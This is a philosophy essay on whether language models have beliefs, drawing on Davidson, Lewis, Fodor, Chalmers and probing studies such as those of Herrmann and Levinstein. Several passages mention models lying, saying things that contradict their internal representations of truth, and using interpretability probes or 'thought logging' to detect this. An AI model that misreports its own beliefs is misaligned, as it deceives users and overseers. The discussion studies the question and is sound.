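Whether a network's reliance on thousands of rules counts against belief depends on which structural test we use. Such a network passes Block's test, because it combines the rules to deal with positions that nobody stored. It may fail Davies's test, because two moves that follow from the same principle of the game could depend on different rules. The conclusions about Oscar and Elmer depend on different rules in the same way in the program with separate entries. If Egan is right that one capacity need not be one inner state, failing Davies's test would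 not show that the network lacks the concepts involved.

Budding (2025) argues that certain features of language models' architecture satisfy the conditions that Davies set in 1990 for tacit knowledge, including causal systematicity, although Davies denied that neural networks could have such knowledge. Tacit knowledge in this sense is not the same as belief. A speaker may tacitly know a rule of grammar that she has never thought about and could not state. Still, if Budding is right, a lack of causal systematicity is no longer a reason to deny that language models think.

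On the supplemented view, a language model that passes a structural test has beliefs only if we can also interpret it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious difficulty for language models is their unstable behaviour. Slightly rewording a question can change the answer a great deal, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs and goals that explains everything a model says. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. In the second case, they say, a model's unstable answers might be evidence that it is lying.

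## The view that internal findings bear on both questions

If a model's unstable answers might be lies, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, then its answers are a poor guide to its beliefs, and it makes sense to look inside the model for them. Many philosophers hold that a belief is an inner state with a characteristic role: perception produces it, it combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and it combines with desires to produce action. On this view, a system has no beliefs if nothing inside it plays such a role, so internal findings bear on the possession question. They also bear on the content question, because beliefs with different contents play different roles, and researchers could try to find out which state plays which role.

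### Belief as whatever fills a role

Philosophers call this view functionalism. In 1972 David Lewis explained it by comparing everyday psychology to a detective's story. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder a man called Body, that X was once Body's business partner, and so on. His story describes three roles without naming the people who filled them. If his listeners later learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard filled those roles, they have learned who X, Y and Z are.

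Lewis thought that our commonplaces about the mind describe roles in the same way. Seeing rain usually makes people believe that it is raining, and people who believe this and want to stay dry usually take an umbrella. Whatever state fills this role in a creature is its belief that it is raining. The state might be a pattern of neurons in Maria and a pattern of activations in a machine. It only has to fit most of the commonplaces.

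Brian Loar developed functionalism further in his 1981 book *Mind and Meaning* by making rationality part of the roles that define beliefs. One requirement is that someone who believes something does not generally also believe the opposite. On this view, someone looking for beliefs inside a system would look for states that are rationally related to one another.

Functionalists can explain why the Aunt Bertha machine believes nothing without a special rule against lookup tables. If Maria believes that the shops close at six, the same state helps explain why she tells a friend so, why she hurries and why she is surprised to see customers at seven. Nothing in the machine contributes to many different replies, because each reply has its own entry on the tape.

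The exact role of a belief is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Davidson, behaviour is action only if beliefs and desires cause it "in the right way". Suppose Maria wants to startle her brother and believes that dropping a tray would do it. The thought makes her so nervous that the tray slips from her hands. Her belief and desire caused the tray to fall, but she did not drop it intentionally. Functionalists have no generally accepted account of which causal routes are the right ones. Researchers can trace the routes inside a network, but they would still need such an account to interpret them.

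### Hedged laws in other sciences

Commonplace generalizations about belief have exceptions. For example, people who want to stay dry sometimes forget their umbrellas. If identifying a kind of thing required strict laws, functionalists could not identify beliefs, but most scientists could not identify the kinds they study either. Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that every science above basic physics relies on laws with exceptions.

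One of Fodor's examples is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people tend to spend the other one and keep the silver. Exchanges of money, such as payments of a debt, take many physical forms, so a physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or". He thinks it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if physics had a single kind that matched them all.

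Fodor's argument differs from the one Davidson called fatuous, which says that greeting someone cannot be physical because people do it in so many ways. Fodor accepts that each monetary exchange is a physical event and denies only that physics groups these events together as economics does.

Fodor also explains how a law can have exceptions when the physical laws beneath it have none. Suppose a law says that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂, and that S₁ has three physical forms:

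- P₁, which by physical law leads to one form of S₂
- P₂, which by physical law leads to another form of S₂
- P₃, which by physical law leads to something that is not S₂ at all

The law then fails whenever S₁ takes the form P₃, and physics explains why. Scientists could remove the exception by treating the three forms as separate kinds, but they would lose the generalization about S₁ they wanted.

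A lecture in the Gifford Archives illustrates Fodor's view with geology. Geologists may say that, other things being equal, rocks of stratum A lie below rocks of stratum B. An earthquake can turn the layers over, but the generalization still helps explain what geologists find.

Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, traces the need for the hedge "other things being equal" mainly to the complicated mechanisms behind these regularities, which work only under certain conditions. If so, the hedge means more than "except when it isn't true", because scientists can investigate what stopped the mechanism from working when an exception occurs. Stephen Schiffer disputed Fodor's view that psychology has true laws even of this hedged kind, and Fischer Servi argues that their disagreement was really about what purpose and content such laws could have.

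Davidson agreed with Fodor that most sciences rely on rules they can't perfect in their own vocabulary, so Fodor's argument doesn't refute him. But it does make the lack of strict laws a weaker objection to identifying beliefs from internal findings. Geologists can establish that a rock belongs to stratum A without a strict law, so the lack of strict laws can't by itself prevent researchers from establishing that a state is a belief. To sustain the objection, Davidson needs his further claim that rationality makes psychology different from geology.

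Fodor also remarks that even if our brains were on the outside, we would not know what to look for, because we lack a theory of which neural events belong together psychologically. Researchers who study neural networks are in much the same position, since they can see every activation but need a theory of belief to know which ones to group.

Fodor's later work suggests an answer to Davidson's argument that a program is only syntax. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) describes Fodor's view that attitudes get their causal powers from a syntactic structure that reflects their meaning. For example, a program that turns any string of the form "P and Q" into "P" responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but it never turns a truth into a falsehood. A mechanical process can therefore conform to logical relations. This does not settle what "P" is about, which may depend on the system's surroundings,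 as it did for the identical programs in the greenhouse and the museum.

### Interpreting Karl, and interpreting a network

Chalmers bases his proposal for interpreting AI systems on a problem that Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagines that we know every useful fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind. The problem is to work out from those facts what Karl believes, desires and means.

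Lewis did not regard this as a practical task, because nobody knows that much about anyone's brain. Chalmers thinks it is closer to practical for a neural network, since researchers can record its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. He uses the term "computational interpretation" for the attempt to work out the system's attitudes from these computational facts and relevant facts about the environment.

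Chalmers says that programmes like Lewis's have gradually replaced programmes like Davidson's, which have fallen out of favour. But he contrasts the two by the facts the interpreter starts with, not by the standards the interpreter applies to them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that Lewis also relied on a principle of charity. Under Lewis's version, we should attribute to Karl, the person being interpreted, even the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. An interpreter with a complete scan of Karl's brain would therefore still try to interpret him as a reasonable person.

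Chalmers claims only that Lewis's approach is consistent with giving internal mechanisms an important role in interpretation. Someone could accept Lewis's problem and still think that Karl's behaviour and history are enough to solve it. To show that the mechanisms matter in their own right, Chalmers needs a theory that connects them with attitudes.

### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers's project, which he calls propositional interpretability, is to explain what a system is doing in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He argues that this takes more than finding the concepts a system uses. Templeton and colleagues found one such concept in 2024, a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But concepts can combine in different ways, so the concepts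 of killing and of humans could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

Knowing which proposition a system represents isn't enough either. A system that represents banks as refusing loans to a certain group might believe that they do, or it might have their doing so as a goal. Anyone judging whether the system is safe to use would need to know which.

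The long-term aim is "thought logging", in which one system would continuously record another's attitudes. Chalmers gives a simple log for a chess program. It lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. More elaborate logs could include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible.

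No log could list everything a system believes. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and such beliefs are endless. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, the most significant attitudes, or attitudes that match a search.

### A theory that gets from mechanisms to attitudes

A thought logger would need a theory of which physical or computational conditions give a state its content. Philosophers call such theories psychosemantics, after the title of Fodor's 1987 book. Chalmers says that most of them rely on one or both of two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. For example, some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If amplifying a pattern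 makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats.

The principles of information and use correspond roughly to probes and interventions, but neither seems to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers favours combining the two.

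If researchers had a complete psychosemantic theory and knew all the relevant facts about a network and its environment, they could in principle work out the network's attitudes. Chalmers admits that nobody has anything close to such a theory and that one may be impossible. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said that philosophers there accept that the project failed. One reason they gave was the disjunction problem. If cats usually cause a state but foxes sometimes cause it in the dark, a theory has to explain why the state represents cats and is sometimes mistaken, instead of correctly representing "cat or fox in the dark". The post's writer thinks the three philosophers were too gloomy and that the theories made important progress.

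Chalmers also discusses the limits of current methods. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they gave it the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something less robust than a person's belief about where the tower is. Probes usually require researchers to choose the propositions in advance and to know whether they are true, and it is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. A model's written reasoning is conveniently already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate, like the model's other reports about itself.

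No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, so if some attitudes depended on facts like that, no logger could always identify them, even in principle.

A complete psychosemantic theory looks very much like the strict psychophysical law that Davidson said was impossible. If Davidson's argument works, Chalmers cannot have such a theory. But Chalmers thinks that partial theories, limited to certain systems or certain attitudes, should be possible, and these could allow for exceptions. He also thinks that believing and desiring plausibly involve one rational principle by their nature: a system that desires something will do what it believes will bring it about. So even his theory would rely on some standard of rationality to identify attitudes.

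### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein want to look inside language models mainly for practical reasons. We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering them a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model cannot receive the dollar and might not want it. But researchers can read and change everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that helps to determine what the model writes. They give four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

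The first is accuracy. The representation should usually mark true sentences as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. It would pass if it marked "Paris is in France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and did as well on other simple facts, but not if it did no better than chance. Researchers cannot use "Humans have free will" in this test, because nobody can say what the right answer is. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They ask for accuracy because it is easier to test than reasonableness and does more to explain why models succeed.

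Coherence requires the markings to fit together logically. A model's representation does well if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and marks a denial of either the opposite way. It fails if it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. Some probes that were accurate on simple sentences have failed this condition when researchers added the word "not". Researchers can test coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation should not mark "even" and "odd" as both very likely.

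The third condition, uniformity, is that the same method of reading the representation should work across topics. If a probe trained on sentences about cities also worked on sentences about plants, that would count in its favour. A probe that worked only for the sizes of numbers would fail. Some evidence suggests that models do not fully meet this condition, even across affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is partly a matter of what is useful to us, and that it could take a more complicated form as methods improve. A system that tracked truth differently for each topic might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation for researchers to read.

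Finally, the model must use the representation as it would use a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined tests, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false, and the model recommends the newspaper, which suggests that it was using the representation. If it had kept recommending the umbrella whatever they did to the activation, the representation would have failed the test. Real cases can be harder to judge, because a model could use true beliefs to lie as well as to answer honestly, and researchers may not know which it is doing.

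Given these conditions, internal findings bear on both questions. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if nothing inside a model came close to meeting the conditions, it would probably not be very useful to say that the model had beliefs. If something did meet them, researchers could use it to find out which sentences the model took to be true, including sentences whose truth the researchers did not know. They could also check whether a model that gave reasons for rejecting a job applicant believed those reasons.

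Friedman and Duede would reply that a state could meet all four conditions and be acceptance rather than belief. The conditions also leave part of the content question open. A probe classifies a sentence as true or false from the model's activations, so it shows what the model believes only if the sentence means the same to the model as it does to us. Davidson raised this difficulty about Art and the word "whale". Testing many related sentences for coherence helps, because a model that meant something else by "whale" would probably disagree with us about mammals too, but Davidson's interpreter would use this kind of evidence as well.

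### Coherence as a norm of rationality

Coherence is a standard of good reasoning, and a purely numerical description of activations does not include it. Herrmann and Levinstein say their coherence condition serves a purpose similar to Davidson's requirement that beliefs largely fit together. Davidson could take this as a concession that researchers cannot first identify beliefs in purely physical terms and then discover that they are coherent. If a candidate representation turns out to be badly incoherent, that is a reason to say it never represented belief.

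Functionalists can reply that they can accept Davidson's point without giving up their view. Loar had already made rationality part of the role, and researchers can test whether a state plays that role. They can measure whether the model's confidence in a sentence and its confidence in the denial add up to one, just as they can measure other properties of its activations. Once they have found a representation that passes, they can apply the probe to new sentences without reinterpreting the model's behaviour each time.

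Davidson's example of length supports this reply. The transitivity of "longer than" helps to define length, but we can still measure length with a rod. Similarly, a standard of coherence could help to define belief, and we could still detect beliefs with an instrument. Davidson would answer that transitivity connects physical concepts with one another, whereas coherence is not one of the concepts used to describe activations. That difference might make the instrument imperfect, but it is not clear why the instrument would be useless.

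The strength of the reply depends on the list of norms it starts from. The rules of logic and probability theory can be written down, so researchers can test for them. But being reasonable also involves knowing which evidence matters and when to change one's mind, and John McDowell has argued against Loar that no theory could fully state what this requires. Herrmann and Levinstein set a much more modest standard. They do not yet require beliefs to change sensibly over time, and they expect a representation to be coherent enough, not perfectly coherent.

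Herrmann and Levinstein therefore concede that standards of rationality help determine what counts as a belief, but this does not commit them to the view that only behaviour can show whether a system meets those standards. If a well-tested representation marked a sentence as true while the model denied it, they could reasonably suspect that the model was lying. An interpreter who had seen only the model's consistent denials would have no reason to suspect this.

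### From representation to action

Goldstein and Levinstein approach the same questions through rival theories of mental representation. They identify five conditions that different theories impose and argue that language models can meet all five.

The first is that inner states carry information about the world. In the Othello experiment, probes used the network's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The second is that these states affect behaviour. A powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations for particular squares, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

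A third condition, from Fodor, is that the states lead to one another and to behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that Othello is enough to show this, because its rules are rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. They also cite work that traced the steps inside a larger model and found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer.

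The fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick prompted GPT-3 with grids of zeros containing a single 1 and examples of how to describe the 1's position. Given examples of only northerly or easterly positions, the model could also describe positions to the south and west. This suggests that its concepts of direction are related to one another as the directions themselves are, although the evidence comes from its answers rather than its activations.

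The last condition is that a process of selection produced the states because of what they represent. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Similarly, training keeps changes to a network's weights that reduce its errors. Unlike mutations, changes to weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should affect whether a state has a function.

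Meeting all five conditions would not prove that models have beliefs. A map, for example, represents a city without believing anything about it. Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they think the evidence that models have these is inconclusive. On the view they call representationalism, which they attribute to Fodor and Fred Dretske, a believer needs an inner state that represents something and plays the right causal role. If a small change in wording stops a representation from guiding a model's behaviour, it is doubtful that the representation plays the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can study what each representation does inside the model.

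Goldstein and Levinstein do not think that producing only text prevents a model from acting, since a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. Agents that write software provide better evidence of action. They divide a job into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution: the agents' goals come from the user's instructions, each session may begin with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals.

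The first two reasons seem weak. An employee can adopt a goal because a manager asks her to, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs. Memory also depends on how engineers build the agent, and the characters in Smallville kept records of what had happened to them. The third reason is more serious because it leaves open whether there is one agent whose beliefs and goals explain what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how a model's strategies in games change when researchers reword its instructions. Researchers could also look inside the model to see whether the same representation of its goal guided it each time.

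## Whether rationality really excludes strict laws

If Davidson was wrong to think that rationality excludes strict psychophysical laws, we may simply not have discovered them yet. He stated his argument so briefly that other philosophers have had to reconstruct it, and they disagree about how it works.

Steven Yalowitz, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anomalous monism, sees a pattern in these attempts. Each one picks out a feature of mental descriptions that is supposed to distinguish them from physical ones and rule out strict laws between the two. Critics then reply either that physical descriptions have the feature too, or that it doesn't rule out strict laws.

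### Holism and indeterminacy

One candidate is holism, the dependence of each attitude on many others. Davidson's failed attempts to define a belief about life on Mars illustrate holism, but they do not explain why nobody could finish the list of conditions. A determined opponent could write a very long definition and challenge us to find a counterexample. Davidson also acknowledged that physical concepts are holistic.

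Another candidate is the indeterminacy of translation. Suppose one translator takes "Paris" to refer to Paris, and "is in France" to apply to places in France. Another takes "Paris" to refer to the point a mile above Paris, and "is in France" to apply to points a mile above places in France. "Paris is in France" is true in the same circumstances on both translations, and nothing in the speaker's brain or behaviour could show that only one translator is right. If all the physical facts are compatible with both translations, it seems that we could not use any physical law to work out what the speaker believes.

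Davidson gave little weight to examples like this. He held that meaning is whatever all the adequate translations have in common, so the two translators differ only as two notations do. A law could then connect a physical state with what the translations share. Yalowitz points out that even if the differences were real, indeterminacy would not rule out laws from the mental to the physical, because several mental descriptions could each be strictly connected to the same physical state.

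### Kim's substitution argument

Jaegwon Kim's reconstruction (1985) relies on the difference between connections that must hold and connections that merely do. Let M₁ be the state of someone who believes that it is raining and also believes that, if it is raining, the grass is wet. Let M₂ be the belief that the grass is wet. Kim thinks that a principle of rationality links the two: anyone in M₁ ought to be in M₂, and we would not say that a person was in M₁ unless we were also willing to say that they were in M₂. Now suppose, for the sake of argument, that strict "bridge laws" tie each mental state to a brain state:

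1. M₁ → M₂ (the rational link)
2. P₁ ↔ M₁ (a bridge law)
3. P₂ ↔ M₂ (a bridge law)
4. So P₁ → P₂.

Anyone whose brain is in P₁ is in M₁ (line 2), so they are also in M₂ (line 1), and their brain is therefore in P₂ (line 3). Conversely, if P₁ → P₂ is a law of physics, we can use the bridge laws to derive M₁ → M₂.

Kim objects that if the bridge laws held, a physical law linking brain states would explain why people with the two beliefs about rain also have the belief about grass. Physical laws could have been different, so the link between the beliefs would seem to be something that could have been different too. But for Davidson, states with no tendency to lead to M₂ would not have been those two beliefs. The bridge laws would also let the link between the beliefs, which has to hold, explain the physical law, which would then seem necessary too. Kim concludes that we have to reject the bridge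 laws if beliefs are to keep their rational connections and physical laws are to remain facts that could have been different.

Yalowitz faults line 1 because it is a strict psychological law, and Davidson denied that there are any. When three premises together lead to an unacceptable result, we can reject any one of them, so Kim's argument gives Davidson no more reason to reject line 2 or 3 than to reject line 1.

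Kim would answer that line 1 is a norm about what people ought to believe, whereas Davidson rejected only strict laws that describe or predict. Yalowitz replies that line 1 must also be predictive. If it meant only that someone in M₁ *ought* to be in M₂, line 4 would not follow, because people do not always believe what they ought to. To reach line 4, Kim needs the prediction that they *will* be in M₂.

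The argument can be repaired by hedging the rational link to say that necessarily, other things being equal, someone in M₁ is also in M₂. Together with the bridge laws, this implies only that P₁ leads to P₂ other things being equal. In 1997 Yalowitz thought the exceptions removed the conflict. In the encyclopedia he decides that this objection fails, because a generalization can have exceptions even if it could not have been false altogether. There should be possible worlds in which P₁ does not lead to P₂ even as a rule, but there seem to be none if the hedged link is necessary and the bridge laws hold. He calls the repaired argument promising but leaves its assessment open.

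One difficulty he mentions looks serious. We cannot always replace one term with another inside a claim about what is necessary. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and the number of planets is eight, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been only five. If the bridge laws could have been false, then a world in which P₁ does not lead to P₂ may be one in which the bridge laws fail. M₁ can still lead to M₂ there, so the physical law is no more necessary than before. To restore the conflict, a defender of Kim would have to show that the bridge laws, if true, are true in every possible world.

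Julie Yoo's entry on anomalous monism in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* presents Kim's argument in terms of how we attribute beliefs. If there were bridge laws, we could attribute beliefs by physical criteria, without considering whether the beliefs fit together. We might then have to attribute a thoroughly incoherent set of beliefs to someone. Tiffany, McLaughlin and Latham have all replied that this might never happen. Similarly, an old adding machine gives correct sums even though its wheels turn by a purely mechanical process.

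A defender of the imagined law about brain state B and Tahiti can use the same reply. Rationality plays no role in physics, but that does not show that B would ever occur in someone whose other attitudes did not fit the belief.

### Principles that nobody can finish writing down

Being reasonable involves much more than making individual inferences. John McDowell (1985) emphasizes broader principles, such as believing the hypothesis that all one's evidence supports, or acting on all the considerations available. He thinks that nobody could write down a complete and final list of these principles. Sometimes we can understand a person only after seeing that our own idea of what is reasonable needed correcting. We cannot foresee such corrections, so any list we made might turn out to be wrong. McDowell thinks this is why there are no strict laws about the mental.

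Yalowitz suggests the simpler explanation that we struggle because we usually lack some information about the person. A man who walks past three empty taxis in a downpour seems foolish until we learn that he left his wallet at home, and learning this does not change our standards of rationality. Davidson seems to have had cases like this in mind when he said that interpretation never finishes, since he wrote about new evidence and did not mention new standards.

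Even if McDowell is right about rationality, his conclusion about laws does not obviously follow. He argues that nobody can fully state what people ought to think, whereas a strict law would state what they will think. No book contains a complete account of good chess, but a chess program's code can determine every move it makes. McDowell could reply that, for Davidson, people mostly think as they should, so what they ought to think and what they will think cannot be entirely separate questions. But people sometimes fail to think as they should, through tiredness, haste or error, so a principle of rationality cannot determine exactly what someone will think on a given occasion, however precisely we state it. Something else must determine it, and McDowell has not shown that no law could describe that something.

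William Child (1993) starts from the rules of thumb we use to understand one another. Suppose Maria believes that the shops close at six and that, if they do, the street will be empty by seven. At seven she finds it crowded. She has to give up one of the two beliefs, but logic does not determine which. The choice depends on details such as how sure she was of each, who told her, and whether there is a festival. Child thinks these details are too complex, and too closely tied to the particular case, to belong in a strict law. He adds that people have no fixed set of aims that could settle every choice.

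However, many conditions must also hold to guarantee that a match will light. The head has to be dry, the room needs oxygen, and there must be no strong draught. Nobody infers from this that no strict law covers the flame. If people's aims vary, a law could include those aims among its conditions, and Child does not explain why it could include draughts but not aims. Researchers have also made good progress in codifying parts of rationality, for example in decision theory and game theory.

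Yalowitz offers a better reason for thinking that principles of rationality have exceptions, which is that they compete with one another. Maria should take account of all her evidence, check her reasoning, and change as few beliefs as possible when something surprises her, but she doesn't have time to do all of this well. If there is no fixed ranking of these principles, each one holds only other things being equal. Some of Davidson's remarks suggest that there is such a ranking, and others suggest that there isn't.

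Some philosophers think that breaking a principle of rationality can be reasonable. Baron (1988) argues that people sometimes benefit from deceiving themselves about things they cannot change, when the false belief is harmless. McIntyre (1990) argues that someone who acts against her considered judgment may act more rationally than if she had followed it, because the judgment may have been mistaken.

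Child does not explain why we cannot get rid of the hedges, but competition between principles would. Still, those principles concern what people ought to think and do, and further argument is needed to rule out strict laws about what they will think and do. Yalowitz suggests combining the point about competition with the hedged version of Kim's argument, but the combined argument faces the same doubt about whether the bridge laws would be necessary.

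### Concepts with causes built into them

In his later work, Davidson gave a reason for the lack of strict laws that does not depend on rationality. Some concepts are defined partly by causes. A footprint, for example, is a mark made by a foot. A mark of exactly the same shape left by a falling branch is not a footprint, but someone who knew everything about the present state of the sand might be unable to tell which of the two had made the mark. Davidson thinks mental concepts are like this too. A state counts as a belief or a desire partly because of its causes and effects, and its content depends partly on what caused it.

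He holds that such concepts cannot appear in strict laws because they are selective. When we explain why Maria opened her umbrella, we mention her belief about the rain and leave out the oxygen in her blood, although she could not have moved without it. In an ultimate physics, everything that could physically have affected the event would count as part of the cause.

Davidson repeated this claim in several essays but never argued for it. If it is right, it applies equally to every science above basic physics, since geologists and biologists also select the causes that interest them. In that case, rationality is not what excludes strict laws, and beliefs are no different in this respect from earthquakes or infections. Yalowitz thinks Davidson may have confused two questions. The first is why mental concepts do not appear in strict laws, which their causal character might explain. The second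 is why we should not replace them with physical concepts that do appear in such laws. Rationality answers the second question well, because we want to know what Maria's reasons were, and a complete physical account of how her arm moved would not tell us.

Davidson also argued that two people could be in exactly the same internal state and still have different thoughts. Suppose one of them learned the word "water" from water, while the other learned it from a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. When each thinks "Water is wet", they are thinking about different liquids. This is a good objection to a law that mentions only internal states, but an older supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a natural reply, which is to add the person's surroundings to the law. Instead of P₁ → M₁, we would have two laws:

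- P₁ & P₂ → M₁, where P₂ describes surroundings that contain water
- P₁ & P₃ → M₂, where P₃ describes surroundings that contain the other liquid

If someone's history also matters, the law can include it. A person who could examine only a brain, or only a network's activations, could not use such a law, but it would still connect physical conditions with a thought.

### Two readings of the rational ideal

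Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, thinks that the argument from rationality seems to work only because it switches between two meanings of "rational". He imagines a "cerebroscope", a device that describes anyone's brain state in whatever detail we like. Suppose it finds a state, @, whenever someone believes that rhubarb is nourishing. Davidson would say that this correlation cannot be a law, because if @ ever appeared in someone who could not reasonably believe that rhubarb was nourishing, we could not attribute the belief to them, even though @ was present.

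Jackman compares this with chess. Even if every small wooden tower we had ever seen was a rook, there could still be one that was not, because what makes a piece a rook is how it moves in the game.

On what Jackman calls the robust reading, being rational means drawing all the consequences of one's beliefs, keeping those beliefs consistent, basing them on evidence and having appropriate desires. No physical theory is likely to capture all of this. But interpreters do not require people to meet this standard, and human beings probably lack the computing power to do so. If the belief about rhubarb conflicted only with some remote consequence of what a man thought about oxalic acid, we would have little reason to overrule the cerebroscope, because everyone has some inconsistent beliefs.

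On the minimal reading, being rational requires only the inferences that anything with a recognizable mind makes. Interpreters probably do have to insist on this. But minimal rationality is so simple that a physical system's organization could mirror it. The functionalist Brian Loar used fifteen logical constraints to build rationality into the roles that define beliefs. One is that anyone who believes that neither *p* nor *q* is true does not believe *p* and does not believe *q*. If we designed a cerebroscope to detect states whose causes and effects satisfied these constraints, it could never report a set of beliefs that failed to be even minimally rational. It would often report beliefs that fell short of the robust ideal, but people often do have such beliefs.

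Davidson needs two premises: that rationality constrains which beliefs we can attribute, and that nothing similar constrains physical descriptions. According to Jackman, the first is true only on the minimal reading and the second only on the robust one, so no single reading makes both true.

A defender could say that Davidson took a middle position, requiring people to be *largely* rational, which allows any particular mistake but not too many at once. This is a fair account of what he wrote, and the requirement is more demanding than Loar's list. But it is unclear why a system's organization could not mirror this requirement too. If researchers can test whether a network's confidence in a sentence and its confidence in the sentence's denial add up to one, they can also count how often the two do not and set a limit on those failures.

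Davidson could also point out that Loar's states are functional, and that a law about abstract organization is not a law of physics. This would preserve his thesis as stated, but it helps him less against someone who wants to find beliefs in a neural network, because researchers usually describe networks by their organization rather than by the physics of the chips.

### From interpretation to belief

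All the reconstructions based on rationality assume that beliefs must be largely rational. Davidson often supported this assumption by describing radical interpretation, in which an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's meanings or beliefs has to rely on charity. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, accepts this account of the interpreter's method but asks why it should tell us anything about what beliefs are.

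Ellis imagines someone who holds what Quine called the myth of the museum, the view that beliefs are inner items on display before the mind. This person could accept everything Davidson says about interpreters. Interpreters cannot see a speaker's inner items, so they have to guess, and assuming that the speaker is rational may be the only way to start. It would not follow that the items themselves had to be rational. Ellis thinks the museum view is confused, but uses it to show that facts about how we correctly attribute beliefs do not imply a theory of belief.

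Davidson could close the gap with a further premise, which Ellis calls (N): for any thinking being, some possible interpreter with access to all its potential behaviour could find out what it believes. If (N) is true, every thinker meets whatever conditions a being must meet to be interpretable. But the fact that people interpret one another is not enough to establish (N). Similarly, some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that all chairs do.

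Some philosophers reject (N). Colin McGinn thinks there could be someone who never let experience shape his beliefs, so that nobody could interpret him. John Searle thinks conscious mental states could exist without any connection to behaviour. Ellis claims only that Davidson's account of interpretation assumes (N) and cannot support it, not that McGinn and Searle are right.

Yalowitz defends Davidson by arguing that if people could be mostly irrational, far too many interpretations would fit anything they did, and we could never justifiably attribute a belief to them. This may be true, but it is again a claim about when we are justified in attributing beliefs, which is where Ellis sees the gap. Davidson has a better answer in his argument that a belief's logical relations to other beliefs largely determine which belief it is. This argument does not involve interpreters, but it supports only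 a fairly modest requirement of rationality, the kind that Jackman thinks a physical system could mirror.

### Two identical networks

Davidson's commitment to supervenience also seems to bring strict laws with it. Suppose that engineers run two copies of a language model on identical machines. The copies have the same weights and are processing the same text, so their activations match as well. Suppose too that they have been through exactly the same training, in surroundings that are alike in every physical detail. If one of them believes that Paris is the capital of France, supervenience implies that the other does too. The same goes for a third copy, or a thousandth. It seems to follow that:

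(D) Anything exactly like this network in its physical state, history and surroundings believes that Paris is the capital of France.

(D) connects a physical description with a belief, and it includes every physical condition that could make a difference. A network whose weights came together by chance would not be an exception to (D), because its history would be different. So (D) appears to be the kind of law that Davidson said could not exist.

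Davidson replied in 1993 that supervenience does not require a given mental difference to come with the *same* physical difference every time. But as Yalowitz says, this only multiplies the laws. There would be a strict law like (D) for each physical form the belief can take.

Whether (D) is a law depends on how strong the dependence is. Davidson said he had weak supervenience in mind, which means that things that are physically alike within any one possible world are also mentally alike. An exact physical copy of the network in a world with a different past or different laws of nature might still believe something else, or nothing. (D) would then be true but might not be a law, because it would not imply what would have happened in those other circumstances. Many philosophers find this too weak to count as real dependence on the physical. Strong supervenience means that exact physical copies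 are mentally alike across all possible worlds. This is certainly dependence, but it seems to turn (D) into a law. McLaughlin (2015), in *A dilemma for anomalous monism*, argues that Davidson is not forced to choose between saying too little and contradicting himself, but that a related dilemma remains unsolved.

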